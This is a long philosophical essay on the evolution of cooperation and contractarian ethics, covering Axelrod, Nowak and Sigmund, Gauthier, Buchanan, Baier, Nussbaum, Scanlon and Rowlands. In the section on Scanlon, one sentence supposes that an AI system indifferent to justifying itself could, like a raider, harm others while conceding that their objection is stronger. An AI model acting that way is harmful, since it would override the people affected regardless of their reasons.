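Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, many from people who had studied the first tournament, and Rapoport's program, tit for tat, won again. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects first and answers each defection with only one of its own. It won by earning good scores with many partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against one another.

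Tit for tat's success also depended on which other programs took part. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When someone entered that program in the second, it came 24th because other programs exploited its delay in retaliating.

In 1981 Axelrod and Hamilton applied the results to biology in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, an article with the same title as the later book. They asked whether a population playing tit for tat could resist invaders. With the tournament payoffs, it can if *w* is at least two-thirds. The threshold for permanent retaliation is only one half. Tit for tat's is higher because it forgives, which a player who alternates between cheating and cooperating can exploit.

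Cooperation also has to get started, and a lone cooperator in a population of defectors does worse than the defectors around it. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that a small cluster of cooperators can succeed. If *w* is 0.9, tit-for-tat players do better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of their meetings are with each other. The first clusters could have formed among relatives.

Reciprocity does not require the players to be clever. A fig tree drops a young fig early if the wasp inside has laid its eggs without pollinating enough flowers. Axelrod and Hamilton also suggested that microbes which live harmlessly in a healthy host may harm it when it is injured or old, because the partnership is then likely to end sooner. In an experiment that Stevens and Duque (2016) describe, 32 pairs of flycatchers could help drive an owl away from neighbours who had earlier helped them, or from neighbours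 who had not. Thirty pairs helped the neighbours who had helped them, two stayed at their nests, and none helped the others. Biologists still dispute how common reciprocity is among animals.

Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, recalled that his interest in the subject came from international politics and the risk of nuclear war. He summed up the finding as follows: reciprocity can make cooperation stable among egoists, without a central authority, if "the shadow of the future" is long enough.

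### Mistakes and forgiveness

No program in Axelrod's tournaments made a move by mistake, but people and animals do. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates on the next move, and they take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. Over a long match with rare mistakes, each averages 2.25 points a move, the same as if both had tossed coins to choose their moves.

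In the early 1990s the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated evolving populations whose members made such errors. Tit for tat helped cooperation take hold among defectors, but a more generous version then replaced it. With the tournament payoffs, this version forgives about one defection in three. Forgiving more often would make defection profitable. Nowak and Sigmund later found that another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, often did better. It repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0, so two players who use it return to cooperation two moves after a mistake. But a player who always defects can exploit it on every other move.

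The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a different remedy in 1986, in which a player who defects by mistake accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. Trivers gave guilt a similar role.

### Alexander on reputation

Much of morality concerns people who seldom meet, and direct reciprocity has little influence on how they treat each other. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), the biologist Richard Alexander argued that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. He starts from the claim that individuals' interests conflict to some degree almost all the time. He sees no real solution to many of these conflicts except compromises and enforceable contracts, and he thinks that people who appeal to morality are invoking such agreements. In an earlier article, Alexander observed that the idea of morality implies altruism or self-sacrifice, even though some moral acts cost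 nothing. Indirect reciprocity explains how such a sacrifice could benefit the person who makes it.

This is the mutual-advantage account's explanatory claim in a biologist's terms. Alexander says explicitly that biological findings do not settle what ought to be so. He also expects people to resist revealing their interests fully to others, which gives them a motive to seem more generous than they are. Reputation can't be the whole explanation, since Hamilton's rule already accounts for some of what parents do for their children.

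### Nowak and Sigmund's model

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, tested Alexander's verbal argument with a model. They paired players at random, one as a possible donor and the other as recipient. Every player begins with an image score of zero, gains a point by helping and loses one by refusing. Each player's strategy is a number *k*, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*.

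In one simulation, 100 players started with a random mixture of strategies, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1. Each player averaged only 2.5 interactions per generation, so two players rarely met twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations every player had *k* = 0, meaning they helped anyone whose record was not negative.

Cooperation was less secure when Nowak and Sigmund let strategies mutate. Unconditional helpers do as well as discriminating ones while everybody is helping, so their numbers can drift upwards. Defectors then exploit them and take over, until discriminating players drive the defectors out and the cycle begins again. Cooperative populations lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

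Nowak and Sigmund next dropped the assumption that everyone knew everyone's score. They let an average of ten random onlookers see each interaction, and cooperation became harder to sustain in larger groups. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the total over time in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Nowak and Sigmund think that language helped indirect reciprocity to develop because talk can spread information beyond the people who were there.

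They also solved a simpler version in which only a player's last act as a donor counts. Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that donors help strangers they know nothing about. A player who refuses to help saves *c*. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient, so in a long game he can expect to be a recipient about once before his next turn as donor, when he can repair his reputation. On that occasion he loses *b* if the donor knows what he did, so his expected loss is *q* × *b*. Helping is worthwhile only if *qb* > *c*, or

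*q* > *c*/*b*.

Nowak and Sigmund calculate that the game must also last more than (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*) rounds on average. With the farmers' figures, *q* must be above *c*/*b* = 0.4. If *q* is 0.5, cooperation needs an average of more than nine rounds, but if everyone knows everyone's reputation, it needs only about two and a third. The condition *q* > *c*/*b* has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with acquaintance in place of relatedness. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak 2006) later listed both alongside *w* > *c*/*b*.

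Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge that in their model, a player who refuses to help a cheat loses a point just as the cheat did, so punishing cheats damages the punisher's own reputation. A player concerned only about his score would therefore help cheats too. Sugden had already described a rule that avoids this problem, in which refusing to help someone with a bad record does not count against the person who refuses. But onlookers then need to know why he refused as well as what he did, and his reason is harder to find out and easier to lie about.

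Nowak and Sigmund find Alexander's claim about moral systems convincing. Their model partly supports the claim by showing that reputation can sustain help between people who never meet again. It is much less informative about what moral rules require, because the players only decide whether to help and have no terms to negotiate.

### The folk theorem

Once people can bargain over terms, repeated dealings can sustain many different arrangements. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem, because it was common knowledge among them before anyone published it. It applies to repeated games with no known end in which players can see what the others have done. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on him. Anyone who departs from the agreed pattern loses more from the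 others' retaliation than he gained by departing.

In the hunters' game, a player can always secure at least 1 per swap by leaving his bag empty. The hunters can therefore sustain the fair arrangement, in which both always fill their bags and earn 3 per swap. They can also sustain one in which the first hunter leaves his bag empty in three of every five swaps while the second always fills his, so that the first averages 4.2 and the second 1.2. The second hunter does badly, but he would get only 1 per swap if he rebelled and both stopped filling their bags. Neither gains by breaking this pattern as long as each gives the next swap at least 95 per cent of the weight of the present one. If both always left their bags empty, neither would gain by changing his behaviour alone.

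This supports the mutual-advantage account's motivational claim by showing that self-interested people can have reason to keep fair rules without a ruler to enforce them. But they can have the same kind of reason to keep very unfair rules, so showing that each person benefits from keeping a rule, given what the others will do if he breaks it, does not show that the rule is just. Theorists have since found strategies that let one player extort an unequal share from another who adapts to them.

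The guarantee that each player gets more than his minimum can also be weak, because the minimum depends on how much harm others can do to him. The valley band had 10 units of food before it met the hill band, but a raid could leave it with 2. The two bands could therefore keep dealing on terms that gave the valley band only a little more than 2.

### Help worth having

All of these models assume that a player gains from his partner's help and loses if it is refused. In *w* > *c*/*b*, *b* is what a player receives and *c* is what he gives up to help, and when these values differ between two players, the condition has to hold for each of them separately. If one of Hume's farmers buys a reaping machine, a day of his neighbour's work might save him corn worth only 1, while he still gives up 2 to help the neighbour. *w* would then have to exceed 2, which is impossible for a probability, so on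 these figures he has no reason to help however often they meet. Reputation doesn't change this if the rest of the village has nothing better to offer him, since *q* would also have to exceed 2. The neighbour would still gain 5 from his help and has done nothing to forfeit it.

The donation game also leaves out force. A player can refuse to help, and his partner cannot make him work or take his corn. When Trivers listed the conditions that favour reciprocity in 1971, he had already noted that strong dominance hierarchies reduce the opportunities for it, because a subordinate animal can seldom do anything for a dominant one that the dominant one could not do for itself.

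## Gauthier's derivation of morality from self-interest, 1986

David Gauthier opens *Morals by Agreement* (1986) with almost the same question Hume asked before discussing the sensible knave. Gauthier asks how a theory of morals can be useful unless its duties are "truly endorsed in each individual's reason" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*). He accepts that keeping an agreement sometimes benefits a person less than breaking it would. He wants to show that a self-interested person still has reason to become someone who keeps fair agreements, and to keep them even in those cases.

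Gauthier assumes for the sake of argument that people are indifferent to one another's welfare. He doesn't think they really are, but a morality that depended on affection would give the knave no reason to follow it.

### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

A straightforward maximiser always does whatever she expects will benefit her most, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser usually does the same. But she keeps a fair and beneficial agreement when she expects the others to keep it, even if she could gain by breaking it. If she expects them to cheat, she acts as a straightforward maximiser would.

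When the hunters swap closed bags, a constrained maximiser fills her bag for a partner she trusts, although she would earn 5 by leaving it empty and only 3 by filling it. She does so even if she knows that this swap is the last, when two straightforward maximisers would both cheat. A straightforward maximiser may also fill his bag for years to protect his reputation, so the two types can look alike until he has a safe chance to cheat.

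Hobbes warned the Foole that others might discover his breach. Gauthier argues that if people can tell what kind of person they are dealing with, they will refuse to make agreements with a straightforward maximiser, so he will never get the chance to cheat them. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) recounts that Gauthier's first version of this argument assumed that people could read one another perfectly, until the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed this out. In the book, people are only "translucent", which Koons (1994) explains as each person having a reasonably good chance of identifying what type of decision-maker anyone else is.

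### How well people must read one another

Suppose people meet in pairs for a single swap. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheat gets 1 and the partner gets 0. If both are honest, each gets 2/3, and if they don't cooperate, each gets 1/3. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one while he recognises her as constrained and cheats her. In all other cases, neither person cooperates.

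A constrained maximiser gains an extra 1/3 when she meets her own kind and they recognise each other. She loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser fools her. On average she gets

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 whenever he fools a constrained one, so he gets

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger. Taking away the 1/3 that both have and multiplying by 3 leaves *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives

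*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 3. Constrained maximisers must then recognise one another more than three times as often as they fail to detect a cheat. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximiser averages about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximiser does slightly better.

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
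|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | about 2.1 |

Constraint is therefore hardest to start where few people practise it, much as a lone cooperator did badly among Axelrod and Hamilton's defectors. It is never in a person's interest if people cannot see one another's dispositions, because *p* could then be no larger than *q*.

Constrained maximisers have an advantage only because they can exclude straightforward maximisers from cooperation. If they had to cooperate with everyone they met, they would get 2/3 from each other and nothing from straightforward maximisers. A straightforward maximiser would get 1 from a constrained maximiser and 1/3 from another straightforward maximiser, so he would get 1/3 more on average, whatever the mix of the two types. If constrained maximisers could identify every straightforward maximiser and refuse to cooperate with him, he would get 1/3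 at every meeting, and they would get 2/3 whenever they met one another.

Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier says very little about how this exclusion would work. It is hard to stop a cheat from using a road or a lighthouse, and doing so may use up the gains from cooperation. She also gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects one rival of cheating cannot take steroids against that rival alone, because taking them also breaks the agreement with the honest athletes.

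Exclusion also has to hurt the person excluded. Suppose one man is strong or well supplied enough to get 0.6 when nobody cooperates with him, and his other payoffs stay the same. Mutual cooperation now gives him only 1/15 more than he gets without it. In the evenly divided population, he has reason to be constrained only if *p* is more than 15 times *q*. If he can get 2/3 or more by himself, no amount of skill at recognising people gives him reason to be constrained.

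### Pretending to be constrained

A person does best by seeming constrained without being so. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2 in the evenly divided population, a constrained maximiser gets 0.1 more than the 1/3 she would get without cooperation. Someone who only pretends to be constrained, and fools constrained maximisers with probability *f*, gets *f*/3 more than that same 1/3, so he does better than she does if he fools them more than three times in ten.

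Gauthier replies that people can get better at judging one another's dispositions. Constrained maximisers have a strong reason to practise, since their disposition benefits them little if they can't tell whom to trust. As they improve, they cooperate more often and lose less to cheats. But cheats have an equally strong reason to practise deception, and Gauthier does not show which side will improve faster. Uzan-Milofsky calls translucency a very strong assumption and complains that Gauthier says too little about whether people have this skill and how they would develop it.

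Gauthier may be right about most people, who find it tiring to keep up a false character among those who know them well. But his argument makes each person's reason to be honest only as strong as other people's ability to see through him. A sufficiently good liar has no such reason, nor does someone who deals only with people much less perceptive than he is.

### After the other side has performed

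Suppose a hunter has become constrained, and her partner has correctly recognized this and already left her a full bag of meat. She would now gain by leaving her own bag empty, and nobody would know. Gauthier says she should still fill it. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, explains the reasoning in two steps: it is rational to acquire the disposition to constrain oneself because people who have it gain the most from dealing with others, and once a person has acquired it, it is rational to act on it.

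Many philosophers accept the first step and reject the second. Parfit (2001) points out that different dispositions can be in a person's interests at different times, and this hunter has already gained everything she will from having an honest disposition in this swap. He also objects that the same reasoning would support carrying out threats. If people can tell how others are disposed to act, someone might benefit from being truly disposed to carry out her threats, because others would then give in.

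Suppose the hill band becomes disposed to burn the whole forest, including its own hunting grounds, unless the valley band hands over its food. The valley band would usually comply. But if it misjudged the hill band and refused, the hill band would have to ruin itself to act on its disposition. Burning the forest hardly seems rational merely because the disposition had been likely to benefit the hill band.

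Gauthier answered this objection in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) by narrowing his claim. He now held that a person has reason to carry out a plan only if she still expects to do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. The hunter passes this test, since she ends with 3 after an honest swap and would have had 1 without it. The hill band fails, because it would have been better off never making the threat.

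The revision deals with threats, but it leaves the hunter's question partly open. She can agree that the whole swap was worth making and still ask why she should give anything in return for meat she already has. In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing cooperators as constrained maximisers. He came to think that rational people aim directly at outcomes that no one could improve on without making someone else worse off. A straightforward maximiser could fairly reply that this builds cooperation into the meaning of "rational".

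The first step still has some value on its own. A prudent parent who expected her children to live among perceptive neighbours might well raise them to be honest, and children raised that way will usually fill the bag without doing the calculation. Gauthier makes a related point about Gyges, whose ring made him invisible. He says Glaucon's "just man" merely accepts that he needs rules and has no feeling for justice, so it proves little that he would steal if no one could see him. A truly just person's feelings would keep her from stealing. Hume said something similar about the honest man, and neither argument gives someone without those feelings a reason to be just.

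### Dividing the gains

A constrained maximiser keeps only fair agreements, so Gauthier needs an account of fairness that self-interested people would accept. He proposes a bargaining rule called minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could get from working together without leaving the other worse off than at the start. Each then gives up part of that claim. If a party starts with *u\**, claims *u#* and ends with *u*, its relative concession is

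(*u#* − *u*)/(*u#* − *u\**).

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets everything it claimed and 1 if it gains nothing. Gauthier's bargaining rule selects the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

Suppose a potter earns 10 alone and a trader earns 20 alone. They can work together in five ways. The potter could earn at most 50 from any of these, a gain of 40, and the trader at most 80, a gain of 60.

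| Plan | Potter gets | Trader gets | Potter concedes | Trader concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 44 | 50 | 15% | 50% |
| C | 38 | 62 | 30% | 30% |
| D | 30 | 70 | 50% | 17% |
| E | 10 | 80 | 100% | 0% |

The rule selects plan C, because every other plan would require one of them to concede at least half of the possible gain. The trader gains 42 and the potter 28, but each concedes the same proportion of what they might have had. Because the rule compares only proportions, nobody has to judge whether a unit means more to the potter than to the trader.

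Gauthier argues that rational bargainers would settle on these terms because neither can expect the other to make a concession he would refuse to make himself. This is persuasive when both need the agreement about equally. But if five other potters live in the village, the trader can tell this one to accept plan D or get no deal. Uzan-Milofsky notices that Gauthier's bargainers all seem to need one another equally, and that they know everything about one another and never bluff or threaten. She concludes that he has built impartiality into his description of a rational bargainer, though he had promised to derive it from self-interest.

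### Buchanan's contract of slavery

The rule also leaves open how to fix each party's starting point. The economist James Buchanan gave a much harsher answer than Gauthier's in the chapter "Constitutional Contract" of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He imagines two people on an island with no law. Each can spend effort growing food, guarding it or taking the other's. They eventually reach a balance in which neither would gain by changing how he divides his effort. Buchanan, following the economist Winston Bush, calls this balance the natural distribution, and he thinks people have no firm basis for a contract until they reach it.

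Both now waste effort on fighting and guarding, so both can gain by agreeing to do less of it. In Buchanan's account, this disarmament is the first contract and the beginning of law. Neither has to admit that the other has a right to what he holds. Buchanan avoids assuming that the two are equals, because he thinks a theory of rights that depends on natural equality fails if people turn out to be unequal.

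If one man is much stronger than another, he may be able to kill him, but he may do better by letting him work and taking what he produces. Suppose the weaker man grows 10 units of food. The stronger man takes 7 and spends 2 of them on searching and keeping watch, which leaves him with 5 and the weaker man with 3. The weaker man then offers to hand over 6 without resistance. He keeps 4, and the stronger man gets 6 and no longer has to search or keep watch, so each is better off by 1. Buchanan acknowledges that this resembles a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong in return for something more than bare subsistence.

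He admits that this is a somewhat tortuous way to interpret slavery and says he includes it to make his analysis fully general. He is explaining how rules could arise between unequal people, not recommending the result. The case shows that mutual benefit proves little, since the slave gains from the contract only because he would suffer even more robbery without it.

Gauthier has a practical argument against bargains of this kind. In his story, masters free their slaves, hoping that the slaves will keep serving voluntarily and spare them the effort of coercion. Once the threat is gone, the former slaves see no reason to serve. Similarly, the weaker man on the island has no reason to hand over his 6 units after the stronger man has really disarmed. But if a master can pick up his weapons again at any moment, the threat remains, and his slave still has reason to serve. The argument works best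 against masters who would find it hard to regain their power.

### Whether the stronger party would accept the proviso

Gauthier instead starts the bargain from what each person would have had if the other had never existed. His version of the Lockean proviso forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, and he measures both changes from this no-interaction baseline. The stronger man on the island therefore cannot count the 7 units he takes by force. The weaker man starts with his full 10, so the slavery contract no longer improves his position.

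The proviso does not require anyone to help the weak. Gauthier imagines sixteen Robinson Crusoes on separate islands, who differ in intelligence, strength, energy and resources. He says nobody has a duty to even out their fortunes, because the fortunate Crusoes did not cause the others' poverty. A weak Crusoe who later meets a strong one is safe from robbery but may still enter the bargain with almost nothing.

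Gauthier tests the proviso on two people who fish the same river. The one upstream dumps waste that spoils the fishing downstream. Suppose this costs the downstream fisher 5, and the upstream fisher could dispose of the waste another way for 3. Under the proviso, the upstream fisher has to pay the 3 herself. Without it, the downstream fisher would have to pay her to stop, and would pay anything below 5. The river ends up clean either way, so the upstream fisher has no reason of efficiency to prefer the proviso, and accepting it leaves her at least 3 worse off.

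She might accept it if she wanted the downstream fisher as a partner. Gauthier argues that a rational person would be narrowly compliant, keeping agreements only if they were close to fair, and he counts terms that reward earlier force or fraud as unfair. A broadly compliant person would keep any agreement that left her better off than no cooperation, so others could exploit her. If everyone is narrowly compliant, a party who wants willing partners has to give up what it gained by preying on them. Uzan-Milofsky asks why a successful predator would bargain on those terms.

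The hill and valley bands from the earlier example show when he would. Each band can claim the whole gain from peace, so Gauthier's rule has each concede half, which leads to the fairer of the two bargains. The hill band could get 22 from that bargain but 24 from a raid. If the valley band is narrowly compliant, refusing anything less than its fair share, the hill band raids. The valley band then gets 2 instead of the 6 it could have had by accepting the unfair peace.

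Now suppose cooperation is more productive, so that peace yields 42 units instead of 34. The fair terms give the hill band its original 20 plus half of the gain of 12, for a total of 26. This is 2 more than it can get by raiding, so the valley band's refusal becomes effective. In general, the stronger party has reason to accept the proviso if its fair share of the gains from cooperation is worth more than it could net by force, and if the weaker party will refuse anything less. A hill band that could take more, or lose less in taking it, would need a larger share to have reason to accept.

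Gauthier admits this limit in the first chapter of *Morals by Agreement*. He writes that only beings whose powers are roughly equal or complementary can expect cooperation to benefit them all. Among unequals, he says, one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and on his theory it would have no reason to refrain. Because complementary powers are enough, a strong party might still have reason to cooperate with a weak one, but only if the weak one can do something the strong one needs and cannot get by force, such as sharing knowledge that it could easily withhold.

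Gauthier adds that people may condemn every coercive relationship, but that they can appeal to a morality grounded in reason only where both sides stand to benefit. On his theory, a slave whose master would gain nothing from free cooperation could call the master cruel but could not show him any reason to stop.

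## The dispute over those who cannot bargain, 1986 to 2011

Gauthier's slave at least has labour that his master wants. Many others have nothing to offer and no means of retaliating, and Gauthier accepts that his theory excludes them. In *Morals by Agreement* he writes that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

Gauthier's critics made this the main objection to his whole account, and philosophers now often call it the vulnerability objection. It is aimed at the justificatory claim, which ties a person's duties to her reasons for agreeing on terms with others. She has a self-interested reason to agree only if the others can benefit or harm her, or if someone else who can do so will act on their behalf. A dying infant, a severely disabled adult and a wolf may be unable to do either, so the claim implies that nobody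 owes them anything unless they have a protector. The critics think this implication is plainly false and reject the claim. A contractarian has to accept the implication, as Gauthier does, or show that the weak do have protectors.

The philosopher Eggers points out that Gauthier and other modern contractarians treat the agreement as purely hypothetical, so a being's inability to consent, such as a baby's, need not exclude it. Its inclusion depends on whether the others would gain from it. A group might feed babies because most will grow up to hunt or pay taxes, but that gives it no reason to feed a child who will die at five. Conquered peoples can agree to terms and do useful work, as the Melians could have, but they lose their protection if the conqueror can make them work without their agreement.

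Gauthier's theory still allows people to be fond of children, just as Hume expected people to be gentle with his imagined weaker species. Critics object that those who cannot bargain would have only other people's fondness to rely on.

### Baier on infants and parents

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that contract theorists had mistaken one unusual kind of trust for all trust. She distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. A shopper who expects other customers not to poison the food because they fear the security guards is merely relying on them. She trusts them only if she counts on their goodwill. Someone who trusts also gives another person something she cares about to look after, with some freedom to decide how. In Baier's example, a well-meaning babysitter oversteps that freedom by repainting the nursery purple, because nobody left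 the walls in his care.

A contract limits this freedom by setting out what each side will do and the penalty for a breach, so even strangers who distrust each other can deal safely. Baier thinks contracts suit people of roughly equal power who can both get the terms enforced. An infant cannot agree to terms or enforce them, and it did not choose its parents, yet it accepts their milk. She infers that some readiness to trust must be inborn, because trust is much easier to maintain than to start.

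The parent's side of the relationship is harder for a contractarian to explain. Baier observes that the duty to care for a child does not depend on any later return. If a father learned that he or the child would die within ten years, he would owe the child the same care until then. In the models of reciprocity, the reason to help weakens as the future shortens and disappears when there is no prospect of a return.

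Baier also offers a historical explanation for this neglect. Most of the famous moral philosophers were men who had few adult dealings with women, and they wrote about relations between free and equal strangers. Wives, servants and slaves seldom had much to promise, and were often traded themselves. The philosophers' lives cannot show that their theories are false, but Baier adds that the men who made contracts depended on women to raise trustworthy sons, and no contract covered that work.

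A defender of the mutual-advantage account has a partial answer. Hamilton's rule explains why parents evolved to care for their children, and a loving parent benefits when her child does well. Baier makes a similar point when she says that the best ground for trusting someone is that your good is part of theirs. Neither point helps a child whose parent feels nothing for it. Baier does not claim to have an argument that would move such a parent, so she is no better placed than Gauthier on motivation. She does better on justification, because most people would say that the parent wrongs the child.

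She knows that trust can also serve oppression, and she proposes a test. Trust is morally bad to the extent that one party relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. Suppose a husband leaves the children to his wife and counts on her fear of poverty to keep her obedient. Once the wife realises this, she is likely to look for ways to stop being afraid of him. If he counts on her love for the children instead, that love would not weaken if she knew.

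Honesty that rests only on fear of exclusion seems to fail this test. But Baier allows that fear has a proper place in some arrangements, such as the policing of crime, so the test does not rule out every sanction. She also admits that the test assumes people have enough pride to resent being used, and that a thoroughly cowed wife might know what her husband relied on and change nothing.

### Barry and Allen Buchanan on usefulness

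The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that Hume and Rawls had each mixed two theories of justice. In justice as mutual advantage, people keep the rules out of self-interest, and the terms reflect what each could get without an agreement. In justice as impartiality, just rules are those that people could accept without pressing any advantage in strength, and people keep them because they want to act in ways they can defend to others.

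If bargaining starts from the hill band's threat to raid, the valley band ends up with 6 units of food, down from the 10 it had before the two met. A mutual-advantage theorist who allows threats to count can find nothing wrong with this peace, because both bands gain by keeping it. An impartial judge would ask why the valley band should lose food because its neighbour is able to raid. Barry thought that people need the idea of justice largely to support the claims of those with little power, and that a theory which merely ratifies the balance of power does not provide that support.

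A contractarian could reply that Barry is telling the hill band what it ought to do without giving it a reason to do it. Barry answers that people want to be able to justify themselves. Many do, but the raiders who most need persuading may not.

In 1990 the philosopher Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) made a similar distinction between justice as reciprocity and what he called subject-centred justice. Under justice as reciprocity, only people who can contribute to the gains from cooperation have a right to share in them. Under subject-centred justice, a person's basic rights depend on her own features, such as her needs or her capacity to plan a life, whether or not she is useful to anyone.

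Buchanan also noticed that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how others have arranged the work. A man who cannot read may be one of the best hunters in a band but unemployable in an office. Whoever chooses the arrangement therefore helps decide who counts as a contributor, and a rule that rewards contributors gives no way to judge whether that choice was fair. This is a good reason to distrust lists of people who supposedly have nothing to give. But it does not help someone who could not contribute under any arrangement. To include her, Buchanan has to rely on the subject-centred view itself.

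### Nussbaum's two questions

Martha Nussbaum made the objection the centre of *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argues that contract theorists have failed three groups: people with disabilities, people in poor countries, and animals. She mainly criticises Rawls, who worked out his principles for citizens able to cooperate normally throughout their lives and left severe disability for later.

*Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis 2005) sets out the argument as Nussbaum gave it in lectures in 2002. She thinks contract theorists fail to separate the question of who chooses the principles from the question of whom the principles protect. Choosing may require reasoning and speech, but a person can benefit from a rule without either. If the choosers write the principles for themselves, they overlook those who cannot choose. A trustee could speak for those people, but Nussbaum replies that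 trustees also bargain for themselves, and that a trustee who would have to pay for a disabled person's care has a conflict of interest.

In *Contractarianism and cooperation*, the philosopher Stark reads Rawls more generously, as holding that people are owed justice simply because they are persons, and that only those able to reciprocate must do so. On this reading, his theory protects people with severe disabilities, but it does so by giving up the idea that justice requires mutual benefit.

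The problem also arises between countries. *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality* (Nussbaum, 2005) starts from United Nations figures showing that the ratio of incomes in the richest country to those in the poorest rose from about 3 to 1 in 1820 to 72 to 1 in 1992. If justice requires rough equality, rich countries owed poor ones less as the gap grew.

Nussbaum's own theory begins with what each person should be able to do and be. A just society brings everyone up to a threshold in certain central capabilities, such as health and movement, and spends more on people who need more help to reach it. Silvers and Francis object that a threshold modelled on the normal human being marks anyone who cannot reach it as a failure, and may encourage others to pressure that person into painful treatment. They also expect the people who pay for this help to resent it.

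Nussbaum brings everyone within the scope of justice from the start, so the vulnerability objection does not apply to her account. To do this, she has to assume that people care about others' good. She makes this assumption openly, because she doubts that anyone can derive justice from rational self-interest.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's contractualism is the main rival to Gauthier's theory among philosophers who still explain morality in terms of agreement. Under its test of reasonable rejection, the valley band needs no leverage to be protected.

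If a principle allows the stronger hill band to seize the weaker valley band's food, the valley band would lose 8 of its 10 units, and some of its people would probably starve. If the principle forbids raids, the hill band loses the chance to raise its 20 units to 24. The hill band's objection is much weaker, so the valley band can reasonably reject the permission and the hill band cannot reasonably reject the ban. The hill band may point out that it will raid anyway, but its power to do so gives nobody a reason to think the permission is justified. Bargaining power doesn't matter at this step, because rejecting a principle in Scanlon's sense means having a good enough objection to it and doesn't require the strength to block it.

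Scanlon's theory can include infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities, because someone else can state objections on their behalf. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an animal's pain gives people a reason to prevent it. But he leaves open whether a trustee could reject principles on the animal's behalf, or whether cruelty to animals is wrong in some other way that his theory does not cover.

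The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks contractualism excludes animals. According to his notes *Contractualism on animals*, agents who want to reach free agreement and have no prior moral beliefs about animals would not agree to rules giving animals basic rights. Carruthers does want to protect every human being, and he argues that people would be wary of any rule that withheld rights from some humans, because others could abuse it and few parents would accept it. On this argument, infants are protected because adults are attached to them and fear where excluding some humans might lead. Contractarians can make the same argument.

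Scanlon's test still does not restrain an agent who does not care about justifying himself to others. A raider can agree that the valley's objection is stronger and raid it anyway. An AI system that did not care about justification could do the same.

### Rowlands and the wolf

The philosopher Mark Rowlands approached the dispute through his life with a wolf named Brenin. He bought Brenin as a cub while teaching at a university in Alabama, and they lived together for about eleven years. In *The Philosopher and the Wolf* (2008), he argues that the story of the social contract reveals how the people who devised it think about others. They see no point in making terms with anyone who can't help or hurt them. The story also rewards deceit, because someone who only seems to keep his side of the bargain gets the same benefits as someone who keeps it, while giving up less.

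Rowlands did not think his duties to his wolf, Brenin, came from any exchange. A healthy adult wolf has some leverage, since he can wreck a house if nobody takes him running. But Rowlands also nursed Brenin through a painful illness near the end of the wolf's life, when Brenin could do little to help or harm him. The memoir is good evidence that one man felt bound to an animal that could not repay him. A contractarian would call the feeling affection and deny that Rowlands had a duty.

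Ten years earlier, in *Animal Rights* (1998), Rowlands had tried to repair contract theory. Rawls's choosers do not know their class, race or talents, because nobody has earned these. Rowlands points out that nobody has earned being human or being able to reason either, so he hides these facts too. The choosers reason while they choose, but they do not know whether they will be rational once the rules take effect.

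Under a rule that allows factory farming, a chooser who turns out to be human gets cheaper meat, while one who turns out to be a pig spends its life in a crate. A cautious chooser would therefore reject the rule. Critics doubt whether a person can make sense of the idea that she might have been a pig. Rowlands answers that she does not need to imagine it literally, because the exercise is only a way to check whether a principle favours some creatures for features they did nothing to earn.

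Rowlands calls his view contractarian, but it is closer to contractualism as defined earlier. In Gauthier's theory, a hunter knows that he is a hunter and that the deer cannot bargain with him. If he has to forget this before he chooses, he may agree to protect the deer, but he needs another reason to keep the agreement once he remembers who he is.

### Trust instead of bargaining

Anita Silvers and Leslie Pickering Francis agree with much of Nussbaum's criticism but think she gives up on the social contract too early. They trace the problem to treating a contract as a bargain between similar people, and instead describe it as a process in which people come to trust one another and learn what to expect.

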